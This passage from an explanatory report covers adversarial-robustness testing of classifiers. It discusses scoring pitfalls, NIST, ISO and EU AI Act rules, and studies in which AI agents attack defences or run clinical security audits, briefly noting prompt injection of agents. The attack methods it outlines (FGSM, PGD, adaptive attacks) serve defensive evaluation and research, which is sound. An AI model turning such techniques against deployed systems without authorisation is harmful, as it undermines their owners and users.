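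Working code can still give a misleading score. Cinà and colleagues note that many libraries return the perturbation from an attack's last step even if an earlier step found a better one. If an attack fooled the model at step 12 but no longer did at step 20, its last step, such a library would count the image as robust. In their own comparison, Cinà and colleagues keep the best perturbation from the whole run.

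### What companies do

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published interviews with 28 organisations about the security of their machine-learning systems. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to protect these systems. The organisations worried most about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and less about adversarial examples. A year later, Bitton and colleagues still described security staff as ill equipped for attacks on machine learning, even though CleverHans, Foolbox and ART were available by then. They objected that these libraries don't account for how an organisation has deployed its models.

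These interviews are now old, and they covered too few organisations to estimate how common testing was at the time. More recently, Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, writes that hospitals use AI models without formal adversarial testing, and that any security evaluation tends to be improvised, incomplete or left to vendors who use private criteria. He supports this with papers from 2022 or earlier, so it describes current practice only if little has changed since.

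### Rules and guidance

The main American and international guidance does not require developers to reach a particular robust accuracy. NIST's report AI 100-2, subtitled "A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations" and published in March 2025, defines common terms for the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. These terms help testers write a threat model, but testers still have to choose the norm, the budget and the attacks. NIST has corrected the report once and noted a further error in June 2025, so anyone quoting it should check for a newer version.

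The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which include the verifiers described earlier. Neither part sets a pass mark, and an organisation that follows Part 2 has to decide for itself which property to prove and over what range of inputs.

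The European Union's AI Act does have legal force. The duties in Article 15 apply to high-risk systems, which include the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

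From then on, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(5) names adversarial examples and describes them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks.

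The Article doesn't specify a norm, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. If the classifier in the example were part of a high-risk system, the text alone wouldn't establish whether 46.5% was enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, identifies difficulties in applying these provisions and aims to help the people writing the technical standards. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, says that how thoroughly to test robustness is a matter of judgement in each case. It also says providers should document their tests, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

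Without a prescribed test method, a provider can get a better score by using a weaker attack. The rounding defence, for example, scored 92% against PGD. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certificate based on such a test may be invalid, so an assessor needs the attack code and the model as well as the final percentage.

### Can AI agents run the tests?

Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do the expert work of breaking a defence. The agents were language models that could run code, read the result and decide what to do next. They had to break 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 used the original research code or another team's version of it, and 24 came from a Google self-study course that rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse.

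For each defence, an agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half of its value on unaltered images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that worked through four tasks:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defended model's class probabilities.
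2. Make that function differentiable, so that it yields a gradient.
3. Use the gradient in FGSM, to check that it points in a useful direction.
4. Extend the attack to many steps.

With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first task on 31 of the 51 research defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. It often got stuck when a defence changed the image in a way that has no gradient. In one case an agent wrote a replacement gradient that was the sum of the image's pixels, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the correct repair.

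The table combines these results with later ones that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the conference version of the study. The ensemble is the strongest combination of agents they tested.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
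| Best ensemble | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is uncertain because the first version of the study gives 6 successes out of 51 in one place and 9 in another. The gap between the two sets of defences is very large even with the higher count.

Old software explains part of the gap. Sixteen of the 51 research defences used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and no model broke any of them, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rises from 21% to 31%, still well below its 54% on the simplified defences. The rest of the gap may come from untidy code, but the two sets contain different defences, so the research ones may also be harder to break.

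These scores don't show that agents have learned to design adaptive attacks in general. Ordinary attacks that need no gradient break some of the defences, and researchers had already published attacks on others, although giving the agents those publications didn't noticeably help. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack in their test doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

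One attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version of the study, so an agent is worth trying for a developer even if it usually fails. All of these scores come from models released by mid-2025, so newer agents are probably better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods.

Eniolade's study, from June 2026, gave agents an easier job. They had to carry out a security audit that he had already designed, with pseudocode for every step. The models under test predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of patient data. Each audit combined four scores:

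- resistance to FGSM, with a weight of 35%;
- resistance to membership inference, which tries to detect whether a patient's record was in the training data, with a weight of 25%;
- calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities match what actually happens, with a weight of 20%;
- the number of small steps needed to move a patient's data across the decision boundary towards a patient of the other class, also with a weight of 20%.

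Recent agents can follow a detailed test plan reliably and cheaply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits within the permitted error, for an average of about 67 and 44 cents per audit, respectively. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. Among other failures, it stopped before writing a report, submitted an empty file and added up the scores incorrectly.

The audited models were logistic regressions and two kinds of decision-tree ensemble, not neural networks. The tree models have no gradient for FGSM to use, so the agents had to compute gradients on a substitute logistic regression and hope that the attack would transfer. The most heavily defended tree models got a perfect FGSM score, but Eniolade acknowledges that the substitute's gradients may not have given the attack a useful direction.

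This affects the rating. The best-defended cancer model scored 90.41 out of 100, above the 80 required for "production". If its FGSM score were 0.5 instead of 1, the total would fall to 72.91 and the rating to "conditional". A weighted total can also hide a complete failure, since a model with an FGSM score of zero and perfect scores elsewhere would get 65 points, just enough for "conditional". Eniolade proposed the scoring scheme himself in another paper, which had not been peer reviewed.

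### After the model passes

The 46.5% in the worked example covers only one norm and one budget. Each additional threat model, such as a printed sticker, needs its own test, and the company has to decide which are realistic for its product. Adversarial examples are also just one kind of attack. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists 84 techniques in the version that *Auto-ART* cites.

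Better attacks may appear after the release. If the company keeps the exact weights and test images, it can run a new attack on the released model and correct the published figure. The same problem affects tests of AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined ten defences and found that fixed tests often overestimated how well the defences worked against an attacker that adapts.

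Bitton and colleagues describe how companies frequently retrain deployed models, often automatically, because incoming data changes over time. The companies check each new version's performance before it replaces the old one, but a version with the same clean accuracy can have a different robust accuracy. Changes to data preprocessing can also affect robust accuracy, even if the weights stay the same.

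Repeating the full test in the example every week would take about 3.3 billion passes a year. A smaller weekly check could use 1,000 images and only AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD attack. If the model classifies 850 of those images correctly before the attack, the check takes at most 1.5 million passes, about 2% of the full test. It would probably detect a drop of 5 points but could miss a drop of 1, because of the sampling error on 1,000 images. It could also miss a new case of gradient masking, so the company would still need the full test after any change to the model's design or to the way it processes images.
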